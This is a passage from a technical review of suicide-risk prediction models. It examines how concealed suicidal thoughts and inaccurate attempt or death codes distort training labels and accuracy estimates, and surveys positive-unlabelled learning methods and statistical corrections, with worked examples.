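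This is well below Naifeh's 95%, but the gap doesn't measure concealment. The survey's confidentiality should have encouraged honesty, but the survey also covered soldiers' whole lives, which gave them more to report.

The first stage of the model used only administrative data. Soldiers were at higher risk if they were younger, from a racial or ethnic minority, or first-generation Americans, if they had been deployed more often, or if an earlier army model had predicted a high risk of suicide for them. The 30% of deniers with the highest scores made 81.2% of the deniers' attempts.

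The second stage added survey answers for that 30%. The strongest predictors were a history of mental disorder, bullying by members of the soldier's unit, responsibility for an enemy's death, and time in jail or custody in the past year. With both stages, the 3% of deniers with the highest predicted risk made 45.1% of the deniers' attempts, or about 30% of all attempts in the study.

That result depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. The 45.1% comes from an ensemble, which combines several algorithms and can pick up interactions between inputs. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.83 in the second stage, compared with 0.62 for logistic regression. With logistic regression, the 3% ranked as highest risk made only 11.4% of the deniers' attempts.

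Bernecker and colleagues tested both versions by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting a model to part of the sample and testing it on the rest. But they had already used the whole high-risk group to choose the survey variables. The retracted brain-scan study by Just and colleagues had a similar flaw, though Bernecker and colleagues had far more people and chose from fewer inputs. Because the ensemble was trained on so few attempts, it needs to be tested on new soldiers before anyone relies on the 45.1%.

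Even if the result holds up, most of the flagged soldiers would be false alarms. According to the paper, the attempt rate in the top 3% is about 1.9% a year. Its tables imply two different overall rates, so the true figure could be nearer 3.5%, but at either rate more than 95 in 100 of these soldiers would have no recorded attempt in a year.

It is also unclear what a clinician should offer someone who is flagged but still denies suicidal thoughts, because the best-supported treatments work directly on those thoughts. Bernecker and colleagues suggest treating mental disorders and helping soldiers cope with bullying, neither of which requires a soldier to admit to being suicidal. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether this would prevent attempts in this group.

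### When patients' own answers predict best

Naifeh told Mason that relying on soldiers' self-report does not seem a fruitful way to predict risk. The results were very different in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022), a study of 1,818 adults seen for psychiatric problems in a Boston emergency department. Patients answered 67 to 97 questions on a tablet and did two short reaction-time tests. The team compared the answers and test results with a risk score based on the patients' earlier health records and with the treating clinician's estimate.

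| Information used | AUC for attempts within 1 month | AUC within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's estimate | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient self-report | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Self-report and health records | 0.77 | 0.79 |

At one month, the difference between self-report and health records could easily be due to chance, because the test sample included only about 40 attempts. The difference at six months is more convincing. The comparison may also be unfair to clinicians, who estimated what each patient's risk would be without treatment. If a clinician's high estimate led to care that prevented an attempt, the estimate would count as wrong.

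Self-report can be the best single source even when it is incomplete. For a yes-or-no question, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If 60% of the patients who later attempted suicide had said "yes", along with 20% of the others, the question would miss 40% of those who attempted suicide but still have an AUC of 0.70, about the same as the health records at one month. In Naifeh's data, the screening questions had a sensitivity of about 5% and a specificity of about 99.8%, for an AUC of 0.52.

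The patients in Boston also answered questions about past suicidal behaviour, traumatic events, family history and psychiatric treatment, so a patient who hid current suicidal thoughts could still give answers that pointed to a high risk. Twenty of the questions, combined with the health records, did about as well as the full set.

People in the two settings also have different reasons to disclose suicidal thoughts. A soldier at a routine check may have a career to protect and no wish for help. The emergency department patients had come because of psychiatric distress, so many of them had less to hide. They were also at much higher risk, with an estimated 12.9% attempting suicide within a month. This explains why 31% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group made an attempt within a month, far more than a model could be expected to achieve among soldiers in general.

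The outcome label also depends on how the researchers identified attempts. Bernecker and colleagues used only the military's reports of suicide events and diagnosis codes for self-inflicted injury with suicidal intent. Nock and colleagues counted an attempt if it appeared in the medical records or if the patient reported it in a follow-up survey. Counting survey reports adds attempts that never reached a hospital, but it also makes the outcome partly a self-report label.

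That could favour the tablet questions. Suppose 200 patients attempt suicide. On both the tablet and the follow-up survey, 100 are open about being suicidal and 100 hide it. If the hospital codes 30% of the attempts in each group, the researchers will count 130 attempts (the 100 that patients report and 30 of the hidden ones). The tablet questions will appear to have identified 77% of the people who made an attempt (100 of 130), when they actually identified 50% (100 of 200).

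Counting only coded attempts would remove this problem but might favour the health records instead, since patients who regularly use the hospital have fuller records and are more likely to be treated there after an attempt. It would be fairest to report results for each kind of outcome separately. Loss to follow-up adds uncertainty too, because only 61% of the patients completed the one-month survey. The team weighted the data to compensate, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

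### Errors in recorded attempts

Some injuries recorded as suicide attempts were not attempts. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) had experts review the records of 5,167 adults with a code for self-injury. The experts confirmed a suicide attempt in 3,250 cases (63%). The other injuries were accidental, had no suicidal intent or could not be verified. Codes from the newer version of the disease classification may be more accurate, and *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* cites a positive predictive value of 85% for them.

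Many real attempts have no code. *Suicide attempt risk in autism*, a study of US health records, notes that the codes have low sensitivity, which varies a lot between settings and populations. Bernecker and colleagues found that army records lacked a substantial proportion of the attempts soldiers reported in surveys. As in Simon's data, people who hide suicidal thoughts may also hide an attempt, so Naifeh's 95% could be too low.

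One attempt can also produce many codes. A patient may get one in the emergency department, another on a ward the next day and a third at a follow-up appointment. In *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* (Bentley, Madsen and colleagues, 2024), reviewers read the notes of 300 patients who had two attempt codes between 1 and 90 days apart. They compared each code with the one before it, and in 835 of 1,015 pairs (82.3%) both codes referred to the same event. The team had chosen patients whose codes were close together, but the share was still 71% in a smaller sample without the 90-day limit.

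These repeats can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have an attempt code in the month after a prediction, but 50 of those codes repeat an attempt already in the model's inputs. A model that flags everyone with a recent attempt code will catch all 50 repeats. If it also catches 10 of the 50 new attempts, its sensitivity will appear to be 60%, although it is only 20% for new attempts. This is called data leakage because the inputs already contain information about the outcome.

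Some researchers avoid the problem by predicting only a patient's first recorded attempt, but this leaves out people with a past attempt, who are at particularly high risk. Bentley, Madsen and colleagues propose counting a repeat code as a new attempt only if an emergency department assigned it at least five days after the previous code. Codes that met this rule referred to a new attempt at least 90% of the time, compared with only 3.3% for codes assigned outside an emergency department, regardless of the gap. The rule comes from a single health system in Boston, so the right number of days may differ elsewhere.

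The team expects leakage to matter most for predictions made soon after a suicidal crisis, such as those in Nock's study. Nock and colleagues left the current visit out of their health-record score, which protects the score from leakage. But if any of their outcomes were repeat codes for a very recent attempt, the patient's tablet report of that attempt could have appeared to predict it.

### Deaths as the target

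A death is much harder to miss than an attempt, but the two labels reflect partly different risks. In Paine and colleagues' models, the risk of an attempt and the risk of death by suicide had a correlation of only 0.29. Women and younger soldiers were at higher risk of an attempt, while men and non-Hispanic White soldiers were at higher risk of death. The AUC was 0.81 for attempts and 0.72 for deaths.

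The recorded cause of death can also be wrong, since an official may classify a suicide as an accident or leave the intent undetermined. *Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race* trained text classifiers on case descriptions of known suicides and homicides from 37 US states, then applied them to deaths of undetermined intent. The version trained on people of all races classified fewer than half of those undetermined deaths as suicides. That estimate is rough, because homicides are probably a poor substitute for the accidents that officials confuse with suicide.

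Misclassified deaths may be one reason some models work badly for some racial groups. Yates Coley and colleagues used two models to predict suicide within 90 days of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits at seven US health systems (Kaiser Permanente, *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models*, 2021). The 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk included nearly half of the suicides among White patients but about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. For one of the models, the AUC was 0.83 for White patients and 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.69) for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

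Misclassified deaths could explain part of the difference in sensitivity. If officials record Black patients' suicides as accidents more often than other patients' suicides, a model that uses race as an input will underestimate Black patients' risk, and fewer of them will reach the cut-off.

But this would hardly affect the AUC within a group. Even if half of a group's suicides were missing from the labels, the measured AUC would fall by less than 0.001, according to the formula for constant under-reporting. The formula assumes that officials are equally likely to misclassify any suicide. In practice, they may be more likely to recognise a suicide when the person had a psychiatric history. The missing deaths would then mostly be of people with low scores, and the true AUC would be even lower than the measured one.

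The small number of deaths seems a more important cause. Suicide followed only 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 65 visits by Black patients, compared with 2,134 by White patients. The same death can follow several visits, and the whole dataset had about four such visits per death. At that ratio, the 21 visits represent about five people and the 65 about sixteen, divided between the training and test data. A model can learn almost nothing specific to a group from so few deaths, and researchers can't precisely measure its accuracy for that group.

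*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that one widely studied model was validated on a sample of 77,973 patients, none of whom were reported as American Indian or Alaska Native.

Missing inputs probably matter as well. Kaiser Permanente notes that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have less access to mental health services, and that clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat their mental health conditions, so their records contain fewer of the warning signs the model relies on. A missing diagnosis can greatly reduce the AUC because, unlike a misclassified death, it directly lowers the score of someone at high risk.

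Not every model has this problem. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* reports similar performance across racial and ethnic groups in about two million visits. Its labels presumably misclassified some deaths too, which is further evidence that misclassification is not the main cause. However, only 899 of those visits were followed by suicide, so the results for small groups must be uncertain. Kaiser Permanente also found no racial or ethnic disparities in the model it uses to predict suicide attempts in Washington State.

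### How few models anyone has tested elsewhere

Most models of this kind have never been tested on patients from another place or period. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models. Researchers had externally validated only 14 (8%), and 26 of the 29 validations used US data. The review's search for new models ended in November 2021, before Nock and Naifeh published theirs.

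The models that researchers tested on new data ranked people reasonably well. The median AUC (the review's "C index") was 0.82 in the original studies and 0.81 in the external validations. These figures come from largely different models, but they suggest that suicide prediction does not always fail outside the original dataset. *Stability of suicide risk prediction models* also found that a model built on visits from 2009 to mid-2015 remained about as accurate and well calibrated in a large new sample.

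Much less is known about whether the predicted risks are correct. The original studies checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 models. Walsh and colleagues' model was very poorly calibrated in both external validations that measured calibration, although recalculating its risks from local data helped in one. Seyedsalehi and colleagues identified five models that both ranked people well and were adequately calibrated in new data. One predicts suicide within a year in people with severe mental illness, and the other four predict attempts or deaths within 90 days of a medical or mental health visit. Among these five, the models that predict suicide deaths still overestimated the highest risks.

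The review rated every development study and all but two of the external validations at high risk of bias. Common reasons were too few attempts or deaths, poor handling of missing data, incomplete checks of accuracy, and unreliable detection of the outcome.

Labels can also make a test at a new hospital misleading. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* assembled 755,322 visits by patients with mental health diagnoses at a Massachusetts health system, 1,141 of which were followed by a recorded attempt within 90 days. The rates in *Complex modeling* (0.65% for mental health specialty visits and 0.33% for general medical visits) would have given about 3,900. The Massachusetts patients may have been at lower risk, or many of their attempts may have been treated elsewhere or never coded. A model calibrated to the higher rates would appear to overestimate risk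 more than threefold. Recalibrating it would make its predictions match the local codes, but if those codes miss most attempts, the new predictions would be far too low.

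## Learning when the negative labels cannot be trusted

Positive-unlabelled learning treats people without a "yes" or a diagnosis code as unknown rather than negative. It can estimate how many of them are actually positive and which ones are likely to be. Researchers have used it to find self-harm that clinicians described in their notes but didn't code. No published study appears to have used it on self-reported suicidal ideation, so how well it would find concealed thoughts is still a matter of judgement.

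### Estimating the disclosure rate from the labels

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so a model's scores are the true risks multiplied by the disclosure rate, *c*. Dividing the scores by *c* then gives the true risks. Since nobody knows *c*, Elkan and Noto estimate it from the model's own scores:

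1. Train a model to distinguish the people who said "yes" from everyone else, but keep some people out of the training data.
2. Score the kept-out people who said "yes". Their average score is the estimate of *c*.
3. Divide everyone's score by that estimate.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have suicidal thoughts, 500 of them say so when asked, and all 1,000 have a kind of record that nobody else has. The model can't distinguish the 500 who said "yes" from the 500 who didn't, so it gives all 1,000 a score of 50% and everyone else 0%. Among patients kept out of training, those who said "yes" have an average score of 50%, which is the correct value of *c*. Dividing every score by *c* raises the scores of all 1,000 patients to 100%, including the 500 who didn't say "yes".

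In a simulation, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of 500 positives and mixed the rest, unlabelled, with 1,000 negatives. They estimated *c*, the share of positives that are labelled, from only 20 held-out positives and got 0.193, close to the true 0.2. The approach also beat the best earlier method on protein records. They could check that result because they had already found 348 hidden positives by hand among the 4,906 unlabelled records, but nobody has such a list for suicidal thoughts.

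### When positives and negatives look alike

The example with 10,000 patients works because nobody without suicidal thoughts has the same kind of record as someone with them, but in practice many people do. A patient who says "yes" has suicidal thoughts, but the model scores the patient's record, and other patients with the same record may not have such thoughts. Those patients lower the score. As dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, the method then underestimates *c* and overestimates the number of positives.

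The next table has the same totals, but the model's only input is whether a patient has had depression. In each group, half of the patients with suicidal thoughts disclose them.

| | Past depression | No past depression |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Have suicidal thoughts | 800 (40%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| Said "yes" | 400 | 100 |
| Model's score | 20% | 1.25% |
| Score divided by the true *c* (50%) | 40% | 2.5% |
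| Score divided by the estimated *c* (16.25%) | 123% | 7.7% |

The estimate of 16.25% is the average score of the patients who said "yes", (400 × 20% + 100 × 1.25%) ÷ 500. It produces an impossible risk of 123% and implies that 3,077 patients have suicidal thoughts, when 1,000 do. In general, the estimate equals *c* multiplied by the average true risk among the people who have the condition, here 0.5 × 32.5%. The estimate is correct only if that average risk is 100%, and no known set of inputs comes close to that for suicidal ideation.

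The scores do limit how many patients can have suicidal thoughts. Even patients who certainly have them report them only with probability *c*, so no correct score can exceed *c*. The highest score in the table is 20%, so *c* is at least 20%. Since 500 patients reported suicidal thoughts, at most 2,500 (500 ÷ 0.2) have them. Bekker and Davis explain that the highest score equals *c* if some kind of record occurs only in people with the condition. Without such a record, we can't tell from the answers where between 500 and 2,500 the true number lies.

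A researcher with an outside estimate of *c*, perhaps from a confidential survey of the same patients, can skip the second step. The researcher can also use *c* to retrain the model with each "no" counted as partly positive. Elkan and Noto give the positive part as

*w* = ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × *g* / (1 − *g*),

where *g* is the model's score. For patients with past depression, *g* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.25, so each "no" counts as a quarter of a positive and three quarters of a negative. This is correct, because 400 of the 1,600 who said "no" have suicidal thoughts.

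### Weighting people by how likely they are to disclose

A single disclosure rate, *c*, can't correct for under-reporting that varies between people. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) proposed a correction that weights each person who discloses according to their own disclosure rate, *c*(*x*). Each "yes" counts as 1/*c*(*x*) positives and 1 − 1/*c*(*x*) negatives, and each "no" counts as one negative.

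For example, if 500 patients in a group of 5,000 have suicidal thoughts and only 100 of them (20%) say so, each "yes" counts as five positives and minus four negatives. The weighted data contain 500 positives and 4,500 negatives (4,900 − 400), which gives the correct risk of 10%. In a second group of 5,000 with the same risk but a disclosure rate of 60%, the weights again produce 500 positives and 4,500 negatives, so the first group's lower disclosure rate no longer lowers its estimated risk.

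The weights also multiply mistakes. If 10 of the 100 "yes" answers came from people who had misunderstood the question, those 10 people would count as 50. Some training software can't handle negative weights.

Finding *c*(*x*) is the larger difficulty. Bekker and Davis describe a way to learn risk and disclosure together, but it requires disclosure to depend only on a known subset of the inputs. That might be reasonable if disclosure depended only on, say, how the clinic asked. However, the surveys of people who had kept suicidal thoughts to themselves linked disclosure to distress, past attempts, social contacts and race, and probably missed other influences. Bekker and colleagues report that allowing for uneven labelling improved their models even when they didn't know how it arose, but improving a model is a weaker result than recovering the true risks.

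### Clustering the people who have labels

*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) presents a method meant to correct for uneven labelling without knowing *c*(*x*). PULSNAR assumes that the positives fall into types and that labelling is random within each type.

It builds on a simpler method, PULSCAR, which assumes random labelling throughout. PULSCAR compares the scores of the labelled positives with those of everyone else. In the depression example, 80% of the patients who said "yes" had the higher score, compared with 16.8% of the others (1,600 of 9,500). If the hidden positives have the same mix of scores as the patients who said "yes", they can make up at most 21% of the others (16.8 ÷ 80), because a larger share would require more high-scoring patients than there are. PULSCAR uses this upper limit as its estimate of α, the share of hidden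 positives among the unlabelled people. The true share in the example is 5.3%, so overlap between positives and negatives makes this method inaccurate too. On Kumar and Lambert's test data, the estimates were much closer, usually only slightly above the true share.

PULSNAR adds the types in four steps:

1. A first model learns to separate the labelled positives from everyone else, which shows which inputs matter most.
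2. The program sorts the labelled positives into clusters using those inputs.
3. For each cluster, it trains a new model on that cluster and all the unlabelled people, and PULSCAR estimates what share of the unlabelled people are of that type.
4. It adds up the shares.

Suppose that among visibly distressed patients with suicidal thoughts, 600 disclose them and 400 hide them, while among those who seem to be coping, 200 disclose them and 800 hide them. The 1,200 who hide their thoughts are among 10,000 unlabelled patients, and the records clearly distinguish both types from each other and from patients without suicidal thoughts. PULSCAR would assume that 75% of the hidden positives are visibly distressed, because 600 of the 800 disclosers are. Since only 400 hidden positives are visibly distressed, it would estimate 533 in all (400 ÷ 0.75). PULSNAR would make a separate estimate for each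 cluster, 4% of unlabelled patients for the distressed and 8% for those who seem to be coping, giving the correct total of 1,200.

The program then turns scores into probabilities. It relabels enough unlabelled people as positive to match the estimated share, choosing them so that their scores are spread like those of the labelled positives, and fits a curve to the new labels. Each unlabelled person gets a probability for every cluster, and PULSNAR combines them as

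*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ).

Someone with probabilities of 30% and 20% for two clusters gets 44%.

Kumar and Lambert tested PULSNAR on simulated data with five types of positives. The types were equally common among the labelled positives, but one was 16 times as common as another among the hidden ones. Hidden positives made up between 1% and 50% of the unlabelled data, and only PULSNAR estimated their share accurately across that range. It also did best on six real datasets, on subjects such as frog calls and dried beans. But when only 1% of the unlabelled examples were positive, the probabilities it gave to individual examples were poorly calibrated.

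PULSNAR can also count hidden positives twice if labelling is random, because two clusters may then be nearly identical and the same people add to both shares. A user therefore has to know beforehand whether labelling is random, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine that.

### Self-harm missing from veterans' codes

*Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest application to a related problem. It used a random quarter of the veterans in the US Veterans Health Administration's records for 1999 to 2019, or 1,329,120 people. Of these, 24,625 (1.85%) had at least one code for self-harm, with or without suicidal intent. The team treated the rest as unlabelled and gave the model their ages, diagnoses, procedures and clinical observations. PULSNAR found 14 clusters.

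| Estimate | Uncoded veterans with self-harm | All veterans with self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Codes alone | Not estimated | 1.85% |
| PULSCAR | 1.65% | 3.47% |
| PULSNAR | 8.77% | 10.46% |
| PULSNAR, adjusted after chart review | 6.18% | 7.91% |

PULSNAR's estimate for uncoded veterans was more than five times PULSCAR's, so the estimate depended heavily on the assumption about labelling. To check the result, the team chose 97 uncoded veterans, one for each percentage point of predicted probability from 1% to 97%. Four reviewers searched the veterans' notes for evidence of self-harm and discussed every case with a psychiatrist. They found documented self-harm in 39 of the 97, compared with the 48 expected from the probabilities.

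The team then multiplied every uncoded veteran's odds of self-harm by 0.58, the number that made the 97 probabilities add up to 39. For example, a probability of 50% became 37%. After this adjustment, an estimated 6.18% of uncoded veterans had documented self-harm (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 8.74%). Codes therefore captured 23.4% of all documented self-harm (17.8% to 31.5%).

The chart review supports the main conclusion that codes miss most documented self-harm, but it provides weaker support for the individual probabilities. Their AUC against the reviewers' decisions was 0.68, whereas correct probabilities would be expected to give about 0.82 in a sample spread this evenly across them. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues attribute the modest AUC mainly to the difference in sources, since the model used only coded data and the reviewers read notes.

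The errors also seem to have been concentrated among the highest probabilities. In the 23 charts with a probability above 75%, the model predicted about 20 cases. All four reviewers found self-harm in 4 of these charts and only some did in another 12, so there were at most 16 cases. In the 24 charts below 25%, the model predicted 3 cases. All four reviewers found self-harm in 3 of these charts, and only some did in another 4. Yet the adjustment lowered everyone's odds equally. The average probability among uncoded veterans was 8.77%, so at least 64% of them were below 25%, where the review gave no sign that the model had overestimated. The figure of 7.91% may therefore be too low, although 24 charts are too few to be sure.

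The count of 39 also depends on the definition of self-harm. It uses a broad one that includes injuries that happened in anger without a stated wish to harm oneself. The reviewers disagreed most about these injuries. In 11 of the 39 cases, at least one reviewer overlooked relevant evidence, even with search tools and up to two hours per chart.

The 23.4% may not apply to other health systems. Veterans' hospitals receive funding for each enrolled patient rather than for each service, so they have less reason to code everything. They also record suicidal behaviour in separate standard notes, so staff may have known about behaviour that was never coded.

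### One event in nineteen

Members of the same group had earlier made a more extreme estimate, that only one self-harm event in 19 had a code. *Imputation and characterization of uncoded self-harm in major mental illness* (Kumar, Nestsiarovich and colleagues, 2019) used insurance claims from US patients with depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. Of 20.8 million hospital and emergency visits, 83,113 had a self-harm code. The team trained an ordinary classifier on the codes and added up its predicted probabilities, which gave an estimated 1,592,703 self-harm visits.

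This figure is probably far too extreme. A well-calibrated classifier's probabilities add up to about the number of labelled positives, however many labels are missing, so missing labels can't explain a total 19 times as large. The paper lists settings that weight each coded visit by the ratio of uncoded to coded visits, about 249 in the full data. If the main model used this weight, its probabilities would be much too high even if no codes were missing. For example, visits with a true self-harm rate of 1% would get a probability of about 72%.

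Three clinicians also reviewed 50 uncoded visits to which the model had given a probability above 50%, and agreed that 27 (54%) involved self-harm. If that share held for the roughly 762,000 such visits, about 412,000 would be uncoded self-harm, and only one self-harm event in six would have a code. These estimates are uncertain because the clinicians saw only the coded data, not the notes. They also found no self-harm in 50 visits that had neither a code nor a high probability, but a sample that small can't rule out a low rate among the nearly 20 million others.

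To test whether the model could recover missing codes, the team removed the labels from a random half of the coded visits. The model identified 95% of the visits whose labels had been removed. But this was an easy test, because visits that lose their labels at random look like those that keep them. If clinicians mostly fail to code a particular kind of self-harm, the remaining labels contain few examples of it for the model to learn from.

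### Thoughts that nobody wrote down

In the veterans' study, Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues could check their estimate because someone had written the self-harm down. There is no such note for a person who has never told anyone about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm cases missing from both notes and codes. Their model gave a probability of at least 25% to 31 of the 48 veterans in whose charts no reviewer found self-harm. They call this desirable because the charts may be incomplete. Some of the 31 may have harmed themselves without telling anyone, but the same result would arise if the model were wrong.

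The model's inputs also depend on disclosure. The second most informative input was a code for thoughts of self-harm, which usually enters a record because the patient has told someone. As with the army models, the inputs contain little useful information about a patient who has never disclosed anything.

PULSNAR also requires every hidden positive to resemble some of the labelled ones. Suppose that, in the example with visibly distressed and coping patients, another 500 patients have suicidal thoughts, never disclose them, and have records unlike those of any patient who discloses them. No cluster represents these 500, so the estimate stays at 1,200 although the true number is 1,700. Kumar and Lambert warn that their method may underestimate the total in this case, but they didn't test it, because their simulations included 400 labelled examples of every type.

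Real data could contain both this error and the opposite one. PULSNAR overestimates when people without suicidal thoughts have the same kinds of records as people with them. The two errors could cancel out, giving a plausible total while the model flags the wrong people.

Some people who conceal suicidal thoughts probably resemble those who disclose them. The Dutch and Australian surveys found less disclosure among people with less frequent thoughts and no past attempts, but some people in those groups did disclose, so a cluster could represent these groups. There is no evidence on whether people who would never tell anyone, including a researcher, resemble those who disclose.

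Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) show in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* that a model can learn even when the labelled positives are completely unrepresentative of the people it needs to find. Their method needs unlabelled data from both the original population and the new one, and the negatives must look the same in both. The second condition would be hard to check for suicidal thoughts, because checking it would require a group of people known not to have them.

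Researchers can also look for missing cases where they are most likely to be. *Accuracy of ICD-10-CM encounter diagnoses* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) did this in seven US health systems by examining injuries coded as accidental, of undetermined intent or with no intent recorded. This could find self-harm that a patient had described as an accident, if the notes contained another clue. But the study covered only patients who had reported frequent suicidal ideation, so it too left out people who had always denied it.

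### Combining sources and correcting labels

Weak supervision builds labels from several imperfect sources, such as a questionnaire answer, a phrase in a clinician's note and a diagnosis code. A program uses how often the sources agree to estimate how reliable each one is, then combines them into one probability per person. In the simplest version, the sources must make their mistakes independently.

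Concealment violates that condition because one decision by the patient can affect every source. Suppose 100 patients have suicidal thoughts and 50 of them hide the thoughts from everyone. A questionnaire and a clinician's notes each identify 80% of the other 50, independently of each other, so each source identifies 40 patients and 32 appear in both. If the program assumed that the sources were independent across all patients, it would estimate that 40 × 40 ÷ 32, or 50, patients had suicidal thoughts and that each source had 80% sensitivity. The true figures are 100 patients and 40%. A third source, such as a diagnosis code based on the same notes, would make the labels look more trustworthy without identifying any of the 50 patients who hid their thoughts.

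Automatic label correction starts with a single set of labels and looks for those that conflict with a model's predictions. One such method, confident learning, estimates how often labels are wrong, ranks the examples by how doubtful their labels look, and removes the most doubtful before retraining. Other methods change the doubtful labels instead. After running PULSNAR, Kumar and Lambert relabel the highest-scoring unlabelled examples as positive until they reach the estimated number. This made their models more accurate on the test datasets.

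Relabeling could do harm when positives and negatives look alike. The depression example has 500 hidden positives. Even with a perfect estimate of that number, the program would relabel 500 of the 1,600 patients with past depression who said "no". Only a quarter of those patients have suicidal thoughts, so about 125 of the new labels would be right and 375 wrong. Elkan and Noto's fractional weights avoid this problem because they don't require deciding whether each patient is positive or negative.

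Researchers often test label correction by flipping correct labels at random and counting how many the program restores. The 2019 claims study used this kind of test, which provides little evidence about concealment because patients who hide suicidal thoughts may not be a random subset. A more realistic test would change every "yes" to "no" for one kind of patient, such as older men with no psychiatric history, and measure how many of those answers the program restores.

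## Measuring a model's accuracy when the test labels are incomplete

A hospital considering a model needs to know how accurate it is, but testing the model against patients' own answers gives misleading figures. Researchers can correct these figures only with information that the answers don't contain, such as the disclosure rate, *c*, or the results of a more private interview with some of the same patients.

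### Correcting the share of people with suicidal thoughts

Researchers can solve the label equation, averaged over all patients, for the true share of people with suicidal thoughts. Rogan and Gladen published the solution in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the result:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

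Sensitivity and specificity here describe the question, not the model. The question's sensitivity is *c*, and its specificity is the share of people without suicidal thoughts who say "no".

Suppose 680 of 10,000 patients say "yes", *c* is 50% and specificity is 98%. The true share is then (0.068 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.98 − 1), or 10%. A researcher who assumed that every "yes" was true would get 13.6%. When a condition is rare, small errors in specificity can change the estimate a lot. Using a specificity of 97% instead of 98% would lower it to 8.1%, about as much as raising *c* from 50% to 60%.

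Researchers can estimate *c* from an anonymous survey of the same population by dividing the clinic's rate by the survey's rate. Correcting the clinic's rate with that *c* just produces the survey's rate again. The estimate is useful when applied to a model's accuracy, or to patients who didn't take the survey, provided those patients are about as willing to disclose as the ones who did.

Some combinations of sensitivity and specificity are impossible. On the routine form in Warner's army study, 1.2% of soldiers reported suicidal thoughts. If the form had a specificity of 98%, mistaken answers alone would have produced about 2%, and the formula would give a negative share of soldiers with suicidal thoughts. So its specificity was probably at least 98.8%.

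The corrected figure can also be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors gives 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the study that measured the test's specificity, which included only 32 people without HIV. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −5% to 10%. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. As an alternative, Edwards and colleagues describe resampling both the main data and the validation data many times to see how much the estimate varies.

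### Correcting the model's accuracy

In the earlier example without mistaken "yes" answers, 500 of 10,000 patients reported suicidal thoughts, and the model flagged 2,600 patients, including 400 of those 500. If disclosure has nothing to do with the model's score, the measured sensitivity needs no correction, and researchers can divide the measured positive predictive value by *c*. For specificity and the AUC, they need α, the share of hidden positives among people who said "no", which they can work out from *c*. Jain and colleagues then give

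true false-positive rate = (observed false-positive rate − α × sensitivity) / (1 − α)

and

true AUC = (observed AUC − α/2) / (1 − α).

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example, the measured specificity was 76.8% and the measured AUC was 0.784.

If nobody knows *c*, the same observed results are compatible with very different models:

| Assumed *c* | People with suicidal thoughts | Positive predictive value | Specificity | AUC |
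|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,667 | 51.3% | 84.8% | 0.824 |
| 0.4 | 1,250 | 38.5% | 81.7% | 0.809 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 30.8% | 80.0% | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 833 | 25.6% | 78.9% | 0.795 |
| 0.7 | 714 | 22.0% | 78.2% | 0.791 |
| 0.8 | 625 | 19.2% | 77.6% | 0.788 |

The AUC hardly changes with *c*, so a rough guess is good enough for judging how well the model ranks people. But a clinic deciding whether to phone everyone the model flags would need a better estimate, because it would want to know whether one in five of them has suicidal thoughts or one in two.

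Mistaken "yes" answers need a separate correction. When 180 people without suicidal thoughts said "yes", the measured AUC in the example was 0.70, while the true AUC was 0.80. Correcting only for concealment would raise the measured value to 0.72. Jain and colleagues give a formula that corrects for both errors, but the researcher has to know what share of the "yes" answers are wrong.

Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on twelve public datasets. They measured each model's accuracy with all the labels, hid many of the labels at random, and then tried to recover the original accuracy. The corrections worked, but hiding labels at random is again an easy test.

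When disclosure rates differ between groups, the correction can move the estimated AUC further from the true value. In the example with groups A and B, whose disclosure rates were 60% and 20%, the true AUC was 0.5 and the measured AUC was 0.63. Applying the formula with the overall disclosure rate of 40% raises the estimate to 0.64.

Researchers who know each group's disclosure rate can avoid this by using the 1/*c*(*x*) weights in testing as well as training. The model's measured sensitivity is then the correct 50%.

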